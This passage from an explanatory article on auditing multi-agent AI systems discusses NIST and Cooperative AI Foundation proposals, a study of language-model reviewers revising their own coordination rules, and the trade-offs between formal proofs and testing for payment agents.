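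NIST's initial project covers only agents inside an organisation, not external agents from untrusted sources, so the supplier's Analyst would probably be outside its scope. This is a sensible place to start, because an organisation can see its own agents. NIST's draft consists mainly of questions and imposes no duties. The agency's staff have continued the work in blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

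The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, summarises proposals that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The foundation wants standard identifiers for agents, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and ways to report incidents. It also suggests using liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward good behaviour. Incident reporting would help identify faults that a single company's audit can miss. If ten customers each lose one payment to the same fault in a supplier's agent, each may treat it as an isolated mistake until they compare reports.

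### Can agents change their own rules and stay auditable?

Change control is even harder if agents can revise their own rules for cooperating. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, tested a limited form of this. Six language-model reviewers, three using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three using GPT-4, judged six designs for a consensus protocol, which lets computers agree on a result even if some of them fail or send false messages.

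The reviewers had different priorities, such as rigorous proofs, simplicity or low cost. Their task was to accept or reject each design. The researchers compared four rules for combining their judgements:

| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto a design | 0 of 6 |
| The average score must be at least 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rules that the reviewers designed together | 2 of 6 |
| The same rules after one revision | 3 of 6 |

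Averaging can hide a serious objection. If three Checkers score an invoice 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63 and the invoice passes, even if the third Checker has found that the bank account belongs to a criminal. A veto prevents this but can block everything, as it did here.

The reviewers' own rules were a compromise. They rejected a design if another was at least as good in every reviewer's judgement and better in one's. They also rejected it if it was too far below any reviewer's favourite. In simplified notation, this second test measures

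regret(p) = the largest value, over all reviewers m, of (m's highest score for any design − m's score for p)

and rejects p if its regret exceeds a set limit. The remaining designs went through a limited number of rounds in which the amount of support they needed gradually fell. A design could pass only if every concrete technical objection had been withdrawn or answered to the objector's satisfaction.

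The fixed rules required every design to tolerate faults in fewer than a third of the computers, keep the number of messages within a set bound, come with complete safety and liveness arguments, and have an explanation of at most 500 words. They also required the decision process to end, keep a record of every judgement, and allow a return to the previous version. The reviewers could change only details such as the limit on regret and the support needed in each round. A change needed the approval of four of the six reviewers and an external check that it followed the fixed rules. The researchers tried one revision, which five reviewers approved.

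This separation helps an auditor, who can check the fixed rules once and then examine a short list of changes. But the experiment provides very little evidence that the separation works well. The researchers ran each rule once, made one revision, and checked the fixed rules by inspection instead of proving that no permitted change could break them. They didn't test whether agents could manipulate the process. They acknowledge these limits and describe the result as a demonstration of feasibility.

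The measure of success is also weak. All six designs had already passed the mandatory requirements, so accepting three instead of two isn't necessarily an improvement. The reviewers revised their rules after seeing the results for these six designs, and the researchers then tested the revised rules on the same six instead of on new designs, which would have been a fairer test.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz suggest similar rules for trading, fraud detection and credit decisions, with legal requirements as the fixed part. The rules would need more than new settings to work for credit, because two of the tests compare each candidate with the others. That makes sense when choosing among designs, but a lender using these tests could reject a creditworthy person because a stronger applicant applied on the same day.

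### Is formal evidence worth its cost?

Formal evidence takes time and skilled people to produce, and it may describe the wrong system. A certificate could then do harm, because managers who trust it might check less. The formal model may also not stay up to date, since prompts in working systems change often.

Tests have the considerable advantage of examining the real system, but they can't cover rare interactions between many agents. Suppose the customer deals with 40 suppliers, each with its own agent, and wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 exchanges with each supplier leads to an unapproved payment. The customer would need about 3,000 exchanges per supplier without a failure, or 120,000 in total. It would have to repeat them all after changing the Checker's language model, whereas a proof about the bank interface would still hold.

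A wrong requirement affects tests as well as formal evidence. If the company forgets that the amount matters, it will leave the amount out of both its tests and its formula. Formal evidence also carries the risk that the model is wrong, which the company can reduce by replaying its logs. Any recorded payment that doesn't follow a path through the model shows that the model is wrong, although a perfect match can't rule out behaviour that hasn't happened yet.

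The effort required also depends on how much the company tries to prove. Systems like TraceFix can check a protocol with fairly little effort, but proving that the Checker recognises forgeries is far beyond current methods. It therefore seems reasonable to require proofs for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and tests for the agents' judgement. For an agent that only drafts reports, ordinary logs and occasional samples may be enough.

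A certificate that rests on a proof should list the proof's assumptions in terms an auditor can check. For the payment agents, the assumptions might be that the Payer has no other route to the bank, that only the Checker can issue an approval, and that nobody has changed the interface since the proof. The auditor could then check each assumption during the yearly audit, and the certifying body could withdraw the certificate if any no longer held.
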